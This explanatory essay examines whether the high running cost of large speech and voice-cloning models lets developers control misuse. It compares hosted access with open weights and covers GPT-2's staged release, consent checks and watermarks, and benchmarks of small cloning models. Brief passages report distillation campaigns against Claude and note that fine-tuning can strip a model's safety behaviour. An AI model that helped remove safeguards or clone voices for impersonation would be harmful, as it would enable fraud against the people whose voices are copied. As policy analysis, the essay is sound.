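# Keeping large speech models on company servers: running cost, release controls and safeguards against misuse

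## What a speech system is, where it runs and who holds it

A speech system is an AI system that produces speech, understands it, or holds a spoken conversation. Phones use such systems to take dictation and read messages aloud. Someone with a few seconds of another person's recorded voice can also use one to fake that person saying things they never said. Some speech systems run on the user's phone or laptop, while others run in a data centre and receive the user's requests over the internet. A system that needs more computing power than a home computer has must run in a data centre, and if the developer owns the data centre, it can decide who uses the system and for what. How well this protects against misuse depends on several facts about hardware, files and software that people often confuse.

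### What speech systems do

Text-to-speech turns writing into audio. Apple describes the usual parts of such a system in a research note on Personal Voice, a feature that builds a synthetic copy of the user's voice. The first part converts text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, such as the h in "hat". An acoustic model then converts the phonemes into a chart of how strong each frequency should be from moment to moment, and a vocoder turns that chart into a sound wave.

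Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. One way is to retrain a general model on the speaker's voice. Apple's engineers first trained a general model on 300 hours of speech from 1,000 people, and the 2023 version of Personal Voice then adjusted it overnight using 150 sentences read by the user. In a test with 44 speakers, listeners rated the quality of the cloned speech 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the real recordings.

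The other way needs no retraining. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that Voice Engine takes a 15-second sample and the text, starts from random noise, and removes the noise step by step until the result is close to how that speaker would say the text. Because the model stays the same for every speaker, a new voice takes hardly more effort than a new sentence. A developer that does not want users to clone voices freely can instead offer preset voices that it has chosen, often recorded by paid actors.

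Speech recognition converts audio to text. *Alignment-Free Text-Audiobox for Voice Dubbing and Full-Duplex Dialogue Synthesis* (2026) cites an open-source recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. For live conversation, developers can chain a recogniser to a language model that writes the reply and a text-to-speech model that speaks it. They can also train one model to take in and produce audio directly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2024. In "full-duplex" conversation, both sides can talk and listen at once, as on the telephone.

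The benefits are clearest for people with disabilities. Someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually takes away speech, can keep a version of their own voice. Software that reads text aloud helps people who are blind or dyslexic, and Apple (2025) has extended live captions for deaf users to its watch. Other uses are for everyone, such as translation during calls, which Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists. In May 2026 the company also previewed a speech recogniser that captions home videos on the device, according to MacRumors' *Apple Previews New Accessibility Features Powered by Apple Intelligence* (2026).

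The main harms come from cloning:

- **Fraud by impersonation.** A caller sounds like a relative or a manager and asks for money.
- **Fake statements by public figures.** A recording of a politician or an executive circulates before anyone can show that the person never spoke the words.
- **Defeating bank checks.** Some banks accept a customer's voice as proof of identity. When OpenAI previewed voice cloning to a few partners in 2024, one of its stated aims was to get such checks phased out.

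Cloning tools already exist, so how much blame a release deserves depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can do with those tools.

### Weights, inference and memory

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and inference is running the trained model to get an output. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that the file is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and, on a suitable computer, a tool. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and can alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

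Running a large speech model takes enough memory to hold its weights, and the speed of that memory often limits how fast the model runs. Many models build their output one token at a time. A token is a fragment of a word or, in a speech model, a short slice of sound. The processor has to read the weights again to produce each one. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, and *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) notes that the chip must load all 140 for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that this takes about 70 milliseconds on a data-centre chip whose memory delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second, while the calculation takes half a millisecond. An ordinary desktop processor gets about 50 gigabytes a second from its main memory, according to an estimate in *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026). At that rate the same read takes nearly three seconds,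 if the machine has enough memory to hold the file.

If it has no room, part of the file must come from the storage drive, again and again. *LazyWeights* (2026) gives a formula for the time this takes. Where arithmetic is not the bottleneck, it reduces to:

time per token ≈ (weights read ÷ memory speed) + (weights that do not fit ÷ drive speed)

Drives are much slower than memory, so the last term soon outweighs the rest. If 100 of the 140 gigabytes do not fit in memory and the drive delivers 5 gigabytes a second, each token takes 20 seconds longer. A user might accept that for a written answer left running overnight, but it is far too slow for live conversation, which needs sound at least as fast as the listener hears it. One second of sound can take a dozen tokens or more. Smaller models can have the same problem. Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, is too big for the memory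 of one small computer board that *LazyWeights* covers, so the drive's speed determines how fast the model runs there.

To get around some of this, engineers can store each weight in fewer bits, which shrinks the file but lowers quality somewhat. They can also build a model out of many parts, known as experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The model then reads fewer weights per token but needs just as much space, because it may use any of the other experts for the next token. DeepSeek R1, a language model of this type whose weights anyone can download, still takes up 670 gigabytes, according to *BOOST* (2026).

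Consumer hardware means a phone, a laptop or a single gaming graphics card that a private person can buy. The cost barrier is how much the price of inference hardware keeps people from running a model themselves. It varies enormously between speech systems. It is high for a model the size of DeepSeek R1, but there is hardly any for Personal Voice, which trains and runs on a phone.

### Three questions that come apart

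The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats a model's openness as a spectrum rather than a choice between "open" and "closed". For example, a developer may publish the code that runs a model but keep the weights private, or publish the weights under a restrictive licence. To control misuse, it helps to know whose machine the model runs on, who has the weights and who can alter the model. These may be different people or organisations.

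| Arrangement | Example | Whose machine | Who has the weights | Who can alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | OpenAI's Voice Engine | The developer's | The developer | The developer, and users only as far as it lets them |
| Open weights that run at home | Mistral-7B on a laptop | The user's | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them |
| Open weights too large for home | DeepSeek R1 on rented servers | A cloud company's | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who can pay for the servers |
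| Closed model locked inside a phone | Apple's Personal Voice | The user's | Apple; the phone holds a copy that its owner cannot readily extract | Apple |

Under hosted access, users send requests to a model on the developer's servers and never receive the weights. This lets the developer apply use controls, which are limits on who may use a system, for what purpose and in what way. Shevlane separates controls built into the software from procedural ones, such as vetting customers or banning an account. A voice service can also require a consent recording, in which a speaker agrees to have their voice cloned. Software then checks the recording against the voice sample. The service can add a watermark, an inaudible signal that lets software recognise the generated audio later. It can also use staged release, widening access in steps with a decision before each one.

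Use controls do little if the user can remove them, so the developer also needs modification controls, which stop users from altering or copying a system to escape its limits. Keeping the weights on the server provides most of this protection. It does not prevent distillation, which is training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, though a cap on the number of requests slows it. Hosting still allows changes that the developer approves. Shevlane describes fine-tuning at arm's length, where a customer proposes a modification and the developer vets it, without the customer ever receiving the weights.

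Open distribution means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Mistral-7B, stored at half a byte per weight, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The user can run it without anyone's permission and remove its safeguards with further training. The developer may attach conditions in a licence, but it can't close a user's account or read logs of how the model is used. According to a summary by the policy institute IISD, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

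Few individuals own a machine that can hold DeepSeek R1, so most who want their own copy must rent servers. To the user this looks like hosted access, with requests going to a distant data centre and answers coming back. But the data centre belongs to a third company, the developer has no control over it, and the user can fine-tune the model as freely as if it were on a laptop. The cloud company could turn a customer away, though it may not know what the customer is running. A model that is far too expensive to run at home can therefore still be outside its developer's control, because high running costs give the developer a hold on users only while it also keeps the weights to itself.

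### Apple's Personal Voice: on the user's device, but locked

Personal Voice, by contrast, is a closed model that runs on the user's phone. Apple introduced it in 2023 for people at risk of losing their speech. Users originally had to record 150 sentences and wait overnight for the voice to be created. The version announced in May 2025 needs only 10 recorded phrases and takes less than a minute, and 9to5Mac confirmed that it arrived with iOS 26.

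In the current design, described in Apple's *iPad User Guide* for iPadOS 27, the owner types and the device speaks the words in the owner's voice, in person, in phone and FaceTime calls, or in communication apps the owner has allowed. The feature requires a passcode and works in US English, mainland Chinese Mandarin and Mexican Spanish, on iPads with an M1 chip or later and on the newest iPad mini. Owners can share the voice among their own devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage. An earlier Apple page describes that link as end-to-end encrypted, meaning only the owner's devices can read the data. The guide permits users to create a voice only on the device, from their own speech, and for personal, noncommercial use.

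Several things hold users to that rule, and they are not equally strong. Some are technical. The user has to read prompts aloud, and AARP, the American association for older people, noted before the 2023 launch that the feature does not accept clips taken from podcasts or social media. An expert it quoted thought misuse would require control of the victim's device, and called that "a pretty low risk". Apple's *Create a Personal Voice on your iPhone, iPad or Mac*, a support page from the iOS 17 period, adds that the device encrypts the finished voice and that permitted apps cannot capture its speech. (A second phone held near the loudspeaker presumably can.)

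Other limits exist only in licence terms. Apple's *visionOS Software License Agreement*, which covers the Vision Pro headset, forbids users to copy, decrypt, reverse engineer or modify the software, and repeats the own-voice rule. A developer's question on Apple's forum, *AVSpeechSynthesizer system voices (SLA clarification)*, quotes a matching noncommercial clause from the iPhone licence. Such terms restrain people who intend to follow them, but are unlikely to stop a fraudster.

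Apple also keeps some power over software it has already distributed. The headset licence allows certain system files, including language models and voice assets, to keep installing automatically after the owner has turned off automatic updates, for reasons that include public safety. This is somewhat like the control a hosting company has over its own servers. However, Apple cannot see how people use the feature because, as Shevlane observes, the developer of a locally installed system cannot directly monitor it. That makes enforcement harder but gives much more privacy to a patient who speaks to their family through the device.

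It is much less certain that such a lock would hold for a more dangerous model. Shevlane lists methods for protecting a model on somebody else's machine: encrypting its weights so that it works only with a secret key, disguising its structure, or building it so that small changes to the weights ruin its performance. But he calls local protection "an uphill struggle" and warns that software piracy defences in general may not stop a determined attacker. The attacker owns the device and can work on it for as long as they like, whereas a hosted model's weights reach the attacker's machine only if somebody steals or leaks them.

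## The argument that running cost gives the developer control

The idea that an expensive speech system is easier to protect from misuse rests on a short chain of reasoning:

1. The system is costly to run, because it needs hardware that private people rarely own.
2. So few people could run it themselves.
3. So most people who use it will use it through the developer.
4. So the developer can set the contexts of use, attach safeguards, watch for abuse and withdraw access.

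AI companies and researchers developed the parts of this argument between 2019 and 2022, mostly with text-generating models in mind. Running cost was not a factor in the earliest case.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions but published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the version with 355 million weights in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Meanwhile, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and arranged for four academic partners to study the model. It found some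 talk of misuse but few explicit plans, and the people talking seemed to lack the skill to do much. It admitted that it would have trouble detecting misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

At two bytes per weight, the largest GPT-2 takes up only 3 gigabytes, so an ordinary laptop could hold it. The public lacked access only because OpenAI kept the file to itself, and this protection was already weakening. A student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group released a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. By November OpenAI had concluded that "security through obscurity" would no longer work, since motivated people could reproduce its results. It also expected language models to move onto phones and other devices, and to take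 less skill and fewer resources to use.

That same summer, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) examined the release question in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, using voice cloning as their main example. They argued that before cloning does lasting harm, criminals have to know about it, be able to use it and find it worthwhile. High running costs make it harder to use, as does a consent check or watermark that users can't easily remove. They also introduced the term "access ratchet" to describe how a technology that has become easy to get rarely becomes hard to get again. A delay can still help if phone companies and online platforms use the time to build defences.

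Unlike GPT-2, its successor GPT-3 was available only through an API, which let customers' software send requests to the model on OpenAI's servers. In the post that launched the service, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models. First, sales would help pay for its research. Second, many of the models were "very expensive to run", so hardly anyone except larger companies could have benefited from published models. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily because it could adjust access to an API but not to a published model.

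OpenAI's post gave cost and misuse as separate reasons for hosting the models. Because the models were expensive to run, hosting would give more people access, including small businesses that could not have run GPT-3 themselves. It would also let OpenAI deny some people access to prevent misuse. The post did not argue that high cost made the models safer.

The controls were fairly strict. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, asking who the end users were, how risky the product was and what the customer would do about abuse. It worried most about open-ended products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. The speech equivalent would be a service that reads any script in anybody's voice, rather than one that reads train announcements in a preset voice.

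Shevlane's 2022 chapter turned this practice into a general approach, which he called structured access. He took GPT-3 as an early example, while noting that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial. He argued that hosting lets a developer control both how a model is used and whether it is modified. A host can set rules about purposes without building every distinction into the model, monitor whether customers comply, and change the rules later. OpenAI treated extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, banned spam and judged social media posts case by case. Users also can't alter the model themselves, because they never receive the file.

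Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, even though OpenAI released it cautiously. He calls it "selective disclosure" because OpenAI chose which files to share and when, but had no control over a file once it was out. Holding back the larger versions was also a crude way to remove the danger, since the smaller ones were worse at everything, including good uses. Shevlane gives a more awkward example in Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get nothing out of it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot.

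He concludes that no amount of partial disclosure can limit people to the good uses, because they will know either too little to use the technology or enough to use it however they like. This applies directly to voice cloning, because the file that restores a patient's voice can also be used to impersonate a bank's customer.

### How well each step holds

The cost of running a system depends on the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model from Meta with 405 billion weights, needs at least eight data-centre chips at about $25,000 each. That is about $200,000 before the cost of servers, or about $300,000 if the user keeps the weights at their original precision. But the paper also describes a model with 8 billion weights, distilled from DeepSeek R1, that performs relatively well and runs on a personal computer.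 Prices also fall, so a model that is expensive to run today may not be next year.

A high purchase price doesn't mean that few people could run the system, because they can rent the hardware. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of $1.80 an hour for an older data-centre chip with the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Eight of those can hold the compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $14 an hour to run at that rate. Setting it up takes some skill, but a group of fraudsters that would never spend $200,000 on hardware could easily afford $14 an hour.

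Most people will go through the developer only if nobody else offers the model. Once the weights are public, high running costs push people towards rented servers, but these need not be the developer's. Some people will use platforms that specialise in hosting other companies' models. The companies running these platforms know which models they host and, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, could monitor them in coordination with the developer. This could give the developer some control, but only with another company's cooperation.

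"Most people" may also be the wrong group to count, because only a minority of users commit fraud, and they have the strongest reason to look for a way round the developer. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that OpenAI expected its staged release of GPT-2 to affect mainly people with low or middling skill and resources. A cost barrier would probably work in much the same way, stopping a teenager with a grudge but hardly slowing down an intelligence service.

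The developer can still set conditions and withdraw access as long as people have to use its servers, but it may not use that control. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues list pressures against doing so: competition to launch quickly, demand for wider access, and customers who leave when a filter blocks harmless requests. Hosted safeguards can also fail. Developers sometimes let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can remove its safety behaviour even when the customer didn't intend it.

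### What the weights do and what cost adds

It is fairly clear from GPT-2 that a developer's control comes mainly from holding the weights. The largest version was cheap to run, yet OpenAI kept its copy from the public until November 2019 by withholding the weights. DeepSeek R1 is expensive to run, but its developer has released the weights and can no longer control who uses them.

High running cost makes this control easier to keep, partly for business reasons. Most customers would rather pay for each request than buy a rack of chips, and the developer can charge them only while they need its servers. It therefore has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, even if its managers care little about misuse. The income can also pay for staff to review applications and investigate complaints. The drawback is that the developer loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away.

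Cost also shrinks the group that could use leaked weights. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Many image models of this kind run on a laptop or even a phone, so almost anyone can use them once they leak. If the weights of a speech model that needed eight data-centre chips leaked, whoever downloaded them would still have to find and pay for a server. Some would give up, and others would rent from a cloud company, which would then have their name. Cost is a weaker safeguard against a government or a large criminal group, since those best able to break into a developer's servers can often pay for their own.

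Finally, a host that pays for every request has good reason to count them, which creates records. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company traced three campaigns to copy its model Claude. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic linked through internet addresses, shared payment methods and details of the requests. In one case, it traced the accounts to specific researchers. A voice service could use similar records to help the police after a fraudulent call. Tracing has limits, however. The campaigns had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

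### Copies and rivals

Those campaigns also show that others can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its file. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it accused of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It warned that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory on distillation. They said Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3.

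Kimi K3 is an open-weight model (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). If the agencies are right, some of Claude's abilities passed from a closely controlled service into a file that Anthropic can't take back. Anthropic and the US government both have an interest in this account being believed, and it is hard to tell how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude and how much from Moonshot's own work. But hosting did not prevent the copying. There is no obvious reason speech models would be safer, since every reply from a voice service pairs a text with a recording, the kind of data engineers use to train text-to-speech models.

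A rival can also do damage without copying anything, by publishing a voice-cloning model as good as the hosted one. The original developer still controls its own service, but people with bad intentions no longer need it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, in which some groups agree to hold back and others gain an edge by refusing. Developers often can't predict when this will happen. Before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether other labs would soon publish something similar, and it had little success finding out how far the replications had progressed.

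Distillation and rivals weaken the cost argument for the same reason. The danger comes from an ability, such as imitating a voice from a short sample, and a smaller model may have that ability too. The high cost of running the large model would then not prevent misuse of the smaller one.

### What changes once the weights are public

Even a leaky form of control gives a developer options that it gives up when it publishes the weights.

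| What the developer may want to do | Hosted access | Open distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | It can close an account or switch off a feature for everyone | It can take down its own download page, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on |
| Correct a fault | One change on the server reaches every user | It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it |
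| Trace misuse | It can keep logs of accounts, requests and payments | It sees nothing by default, though a cloud or hosting company may know something |
| Refuse a use | It can turn away a customer, a purpose or a single request | It can forbid the use in a licence, and any built-in filter lasts until a user removes it |

A developer may learn that people are fooling its consent check by playing back an old recording of the victim. If it hosts the model, it can suspend cloning that afternoon, repair the check and search its logs for earlier cases. If it has published the weights, it can issue a repaired version, but fraudsters will keep using the old one, even though honest users will probably update.

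Each of these powers has a drawback for users. A host that can correct a model overnight can also change it without notice, which inconveniences businesses and is worse for scientists trying to repeat an experiment. Logs that help to trace a fraudster also record what a patient said to their family. Filters for suspicious requests will also block some innocent ones.

Solaiman describes the choices between these extremes as a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Her "hosted access" means a simple interface for trying a model, while an API lets customers build products on it. Both keep the model on the developer's servers, so both count as hosted access as defined earlier. Open distribution covers the downloadable level, where the developer publishes the weights but may withhold, for example, the training data, and the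 fully open level, where it publishes everything. Staged release fits the gradient awkwardly because it describes a process over time. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and ended up downloadable.

She discusses running cost at the downloadable level. Consumer hardware is unlikely to support large and powerful models, she writes, so someone allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. Two years later Solaiman and colleagues made this the theme of *Beyond Release*, which separates release (whether a developer makes something available) from access (whether people have the money, equipment and skill to use it). By that distinction, the cost argument mistakes a limit on access for a limit on release. People with enough money can overcome the limit on access, and the developer doesn't control who those people are.

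Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that language models with fewer than six billion weights were mostly released fairly openly, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. But a company can publish a very large model if it wants to, as DeepSeek later did with R1, so this pattern doesn't show that expensive models naturally stay on their developers' servers.

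### Who controls the developer

Hosting gives the developer a good deal of power over other people. The developer decides which customers to serve, which uses are acceptable and when to change those rules. Solaiman warns that a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, can impose their own values on users everywhere. Kapoor and colleagues object that developers of closed models make these decisions unilaterally. With speech models, the decisions can be very personal. A company might refuse to let someone recreate a dead parent's voice, or withdraw the service a patient uses to speak. Hosting can also limit how many people get access. In 2020 OpenAI started its academic programme with a very limited number of researchers, although tens of thousands had applied.

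Shevlane answers the objection by pointing out that the developer need not have the final say. Governments could set rules for access, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, or independent bodies could set the standards. He also suggests a shared platform that would host models from many developers, with experts deciding who may use each one.

He also questions whether publishing the weights really spreads power. Publishing them lets each person use the model as they like, but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. If "democratising" AI means deciding together how people use it, open distribution makes that harder, because nobody can enforce the decision. Some technologies also mainly help those who already have power. He notes that handcuffs are widely available, but owning them doesn't give people the power to arrest others, and an employee can't use workplace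 surveillance software to monitor the boss.

The point about governance is sound but limited. A company can host a model and still be subject to outside control. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), for example, proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. But outside control answers the objection only where such a body exists and can overrule the company. When OpenAI reviewed applications to use GPT-3, it made and enforced its own rules.

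Shevlane's distinction between freedom and power is useful, though it undervalues freedom. A customer who can take a published model elsewhere has some influence over a host, because the host could lose their business. The handcuffs comparison fits speech badly. Handcuffs help the police because the law allows them to use handcuffs, but a cloned voice works equally well for someone with no authority. Wide access to cloning would help patients with very little power, but it would also help petty criminals. That is a reason to control misuse, but it does not show that the developer should have that control.

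### The best case for publishing the weights

Kapoor and colleagues begin their case for openness with what people can do only if they have the weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines instead of sending patients' words to another company, as hosted access requires. Developers can adapt an open model to languages that its maker neglected. For speech models, this could matter a great deal to small communities, since a company may see little profit in serving them.

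Research also depends on openness. Scientists who want to understand how a model works internally usually need its weights, and those who want to repeat an old experiment need a model that its developer hasn't retired. Some of this research improves safety, such as the use of open models to develop watermarks for generated text. Open models also make it less likely that thousands of products share a hidden flaw because they all depend on one company's model. Kapoor and colleagues note that these benefits have limits. For instance, researchers can't tell from the weights alone what data a model was trained on, and many research questions require that data.

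They also challenge the evidence that openness does harm. They examined seven studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. For voice-cloning scams, they used Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper and found little direct comparison of open models with closed ones or other tools. A fair comparison also has to count the failures of hosted safeguards.

But an incomplete study is not evidence that the risk is low. In one of their own examples, they conclude that open image models have added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, because users can fine-tune a model to depict a specific person and need very little hardware to run it. They judge the added risk low for software that finds security flaws, where defenders can use the same tools. Voice cloning seems closer to the image case, because it also targets a specific person and some cloning software already runs on a phone.

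If a speech model really is expensive to run, the expense limits the benefits of publishing its weights as well as the risks. Universities, hospitals and companies could afford to use the published weights, but most patients and many independent researchers could not. A developer could offer part of the research benefit without publishing anything. Shevlane suggests that outside scientists could send the developer a tool for studying the model, and the developer would run it on its own servers and return the results. This would not help a hospital that can't let recordings leave the building, and the developer would still choose which scientists to trust.

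## Measurements of how long the cost barrier lasts

A cost barrier lasts until a model with the same ability fits on hardware that ordinary people own. Models that can copy voices already fit on such hardware. Models that match the general abilities of the best language models have recently taken between six months and a year to do so.

### How much memory and computing a model needs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. The table compares two bytes per weight with the half a byte (four bits) that people often use at home.

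| Weights | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each | Fits on a 32-gigabyte gaming card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.2 GB | 0.05 GB | Yes |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | Yes |
| 40 billion | 80 GB | 20 GB | Only at half a byte |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | No |

The card in the last column is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 in August 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the card can hold a language model with about 40 billion weights. That leaves about 7 gigabytes for the model's working record of the text so far and 2 for other software. The older RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes of memory, can hold about 27 billion weights. A trillion-weight model would need sixteen RTX 5090s for its weights alone.

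The hardware must also be fast enough. In each step, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so:

operations per second ≈ 2 × weights × steps per second

VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that Microsoft published in 2025 and then withdrew, takes 7.5 steps to make one second of sound, while several rivals take 25 or 50 (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *VibeVoice Technical Report*). The larger version contains a language model with 7 billion weights, so it needs about 2 × 7 billion × 7.5, or 0.1 trillion, operations for each second of sound. A current gaming card can do tens of trillions of operations a second.

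The true figure is higher because the language model is only part of the system. At each step, a smaller network refines random noise ten times to produce a description of the sound. A decoder with about 340 million weights then turns that description into a sound wave. But the card would fall behind only if this extra work multiplied the total by hundreds.

Memory speed is usually the tighter limit. At half a byte per weight, the hardware has to read 3.5 gigabytes 7.5 times a second, or about 26 gigabytes a second. An ordinary desktop processor can read from its main memory at roughly twice that speed, so the language model could keep pace with speech even without a gaming graphics card. At two bytes per weight, it would need 105 gigabytes a second, which is more than the desktop's memory can supply.

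A trillion-weight model is harder to run at home, even if it uses only a few of its experts at a time. Suppose it uses 40 billion weights per step and also takes 7.5 steps a second. A gaming card can easily do the required 0.6 trillion operations a second, but it has no room for the other 960 billion weights. A workstation with 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory could hold the compressed file, but it would have to read 20 gigabytes per step. That takes 0.4 seconds at desktop speeds, three times too long for live speech. Some machines have faster memory, but few private individuals own one. Memory, rather than arithmetic, is therefore the main obstacle to running very large models at home.

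### From WaveNet to a three-dollar chip

Speech models have crossed this barrier before. In 2016 the AI company DeepMind introduced WaveNet, which sounded much more natural than earlier systems but built the sound wave one sample at a time, with 16,000 samples for each second of audio. It was too demanding for consumer products, according to *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017). A year later, a new version ran 1,000 times faster and made one second of speech in 50 milliseconds, so the original must have taken about 50 seconds. A later account, Google DeepMind's *WaveNet*, reports that early versions took hours, which doesn't fit the thousandfold figure unless it refers to even slower prototypes.

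The speed came mainly from distillation. *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin, 2017) describes using the full model to train a smaller "student" network. The student turned random noise into a whole stretch of sound at once, instead of one sample at a time. The full model scored each sample, and training adjusted the student until its output matched what the full model would have produced. Listeners rated both models 4.41 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.67 for human speech, so they heard no loss of quality from the gain in speed.

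The faster WaveNet still ran in Google's data centres. But DeepMind also developed a simpler model, WaveRNN, that could run on a phone.

DeepMind was distilling its own model, but Kokoro was distilled partly from other companies' models. Kokoro is an open-weight text-to-speech model from January 2025 with 82 million weights and 54 preset voices. According to its model card, hexgrad's *Kokoro 82M*, the training data included synthetic audio from "closed TTS models from large providers". The card doesn't name the providers or give the share of synthetic audio. Some of the quality that companies had kept on their servers thus probably ended up in a small file that anyone can download. Renting the chips for training cost about $1,000. By April 2025, hosting companies were charging less than six cents for an hour of Kokoro's speech.

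Other developers have built even smaller models. *Antalia-2 Mini* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 7.6 million weights that was trained entirely on synthetic speech. KittenML's *Kitten TTS* has 15 million weights, takes up less than 25 megabytes and needs no graphics card. The English voice in *sanoTTS* (2026) has only 567,008 weights and was trained from a larger model of the same voice. According to Ampixa's *sanoTTS* page, voices from this family run in real time on a chip costing about $3.

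Kokoro, Kitten TTS and sanoTTS speak in preset voices, so a user can't simply give them a recording to imitate. They show that clear synthetic speech now costs almost nothing to produce, but provide much less evidence about cloning.

Pocket TTS, which the French research lab Kyutai released in January 2026, is better evidence. It has 100 million weights and can clone a voice from a sound file. eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* reports that five seconds of audio is enough. According to Kyutai's documentation, *Pocket TTS*, the model generates speech about six times faster than real time on two processor cores of a MacBook Air. Kyutai saw no improvement with a graphics card because the model is so small. Volunteers have made versions that run in a web browser.

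Kyutai's website lets visitors choose from a list of voices, but people who run the model on their own machines can clone the voice in any audio sample, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page. Voice cloning, the riskier feature, is therefore available to people who run the model themselves, and cost does not keep them from using it.

### How much size matters for copying a voice

A large model might still copy voices much better than a small one. Researchers usually measure the likeness with software that turns each recording into a list of numbers describing the speaker's voice, then calculates how closely two lists match. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

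*LeanTTS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare its own small models with published results for larger ones. Each model had to use a short recording to imitate a speaker who was not in its training data.

| Model | Weights | Similarity in Mandarin | Similarity in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3 | Over 1.8 billion | 78.1 | 72.0 |
| Spark-TTS | 663 million | 67.1 | 58.7 |
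| MOSS-TTS-Nano | 139 million | 64.1 | 49.9 |
| ZipVoice | 136 million | 75.2 | 69.6 |
| LeanTTS, larger version | 31 million | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| LeanTTS, smaller version | 19 million | 62.3 | 48.3 |

Size clearly matters at the bottom of the table. When Lu and colleagues cut ZipVoice down to make LeanTTS, similarity in English fell by 21 points. Higher up, design seems to matter more than size. ZipVoice comes within three points of CosyVoice 3 with less than a tenth of the weights, and it easily beats Spark-TTS, which is almost five times its size.

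Even CosyVoice 3 is small compared with language models. If it has about 2 billion weights, it takes up 4 gigabytes at two bytes each, which many laptops can hold. The trade-off between size and similarity is therefore mostly among models that already fit on consumer hardware.

The smaller LeanTTS generates speech about 20 times faster than real time on one processor thread of a MacBook Pro. On the same test, a sped-up version of ZipVoice took 1.7 seconds to generate each second of speech. That is too slow for a live call but fast enough for a fraudster preparing a voicemail.

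A small model can also copy a voice well if it is trained on enough recordings of that voice. Lu and colleagues trained the smaller LeanTTS on eight speakers, using about 300 hours of Mandarin and 300 hours of English from each. For those speakers, it scored 77.2 in Mandarin, slightly below CosyVoice 3, and 76.6 in English, above CosyVoice 3. Few private individuals have that much audio online, but some politicians and broadcasters do.

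Two other comparisons had mixed results. *JaiTTS* (2026) tested two versions of the model Qwen3-TTS in Thai, one with 0.6 billion weights and one with 1.7 billion. On short passages, both scored 0.62 for similarity (on a scale where 1 is perfect), although the larger one made fewer pronunciation errors. For VibeVoice, similarity on long conversations rose from 0.55 with 1.5 billion weights to 0.69 with 7 billion, but the smaller version also scored 0.69 on short English sentences. Extra size may matter more for keeping a voice steady through a long recording than for copying it initially.

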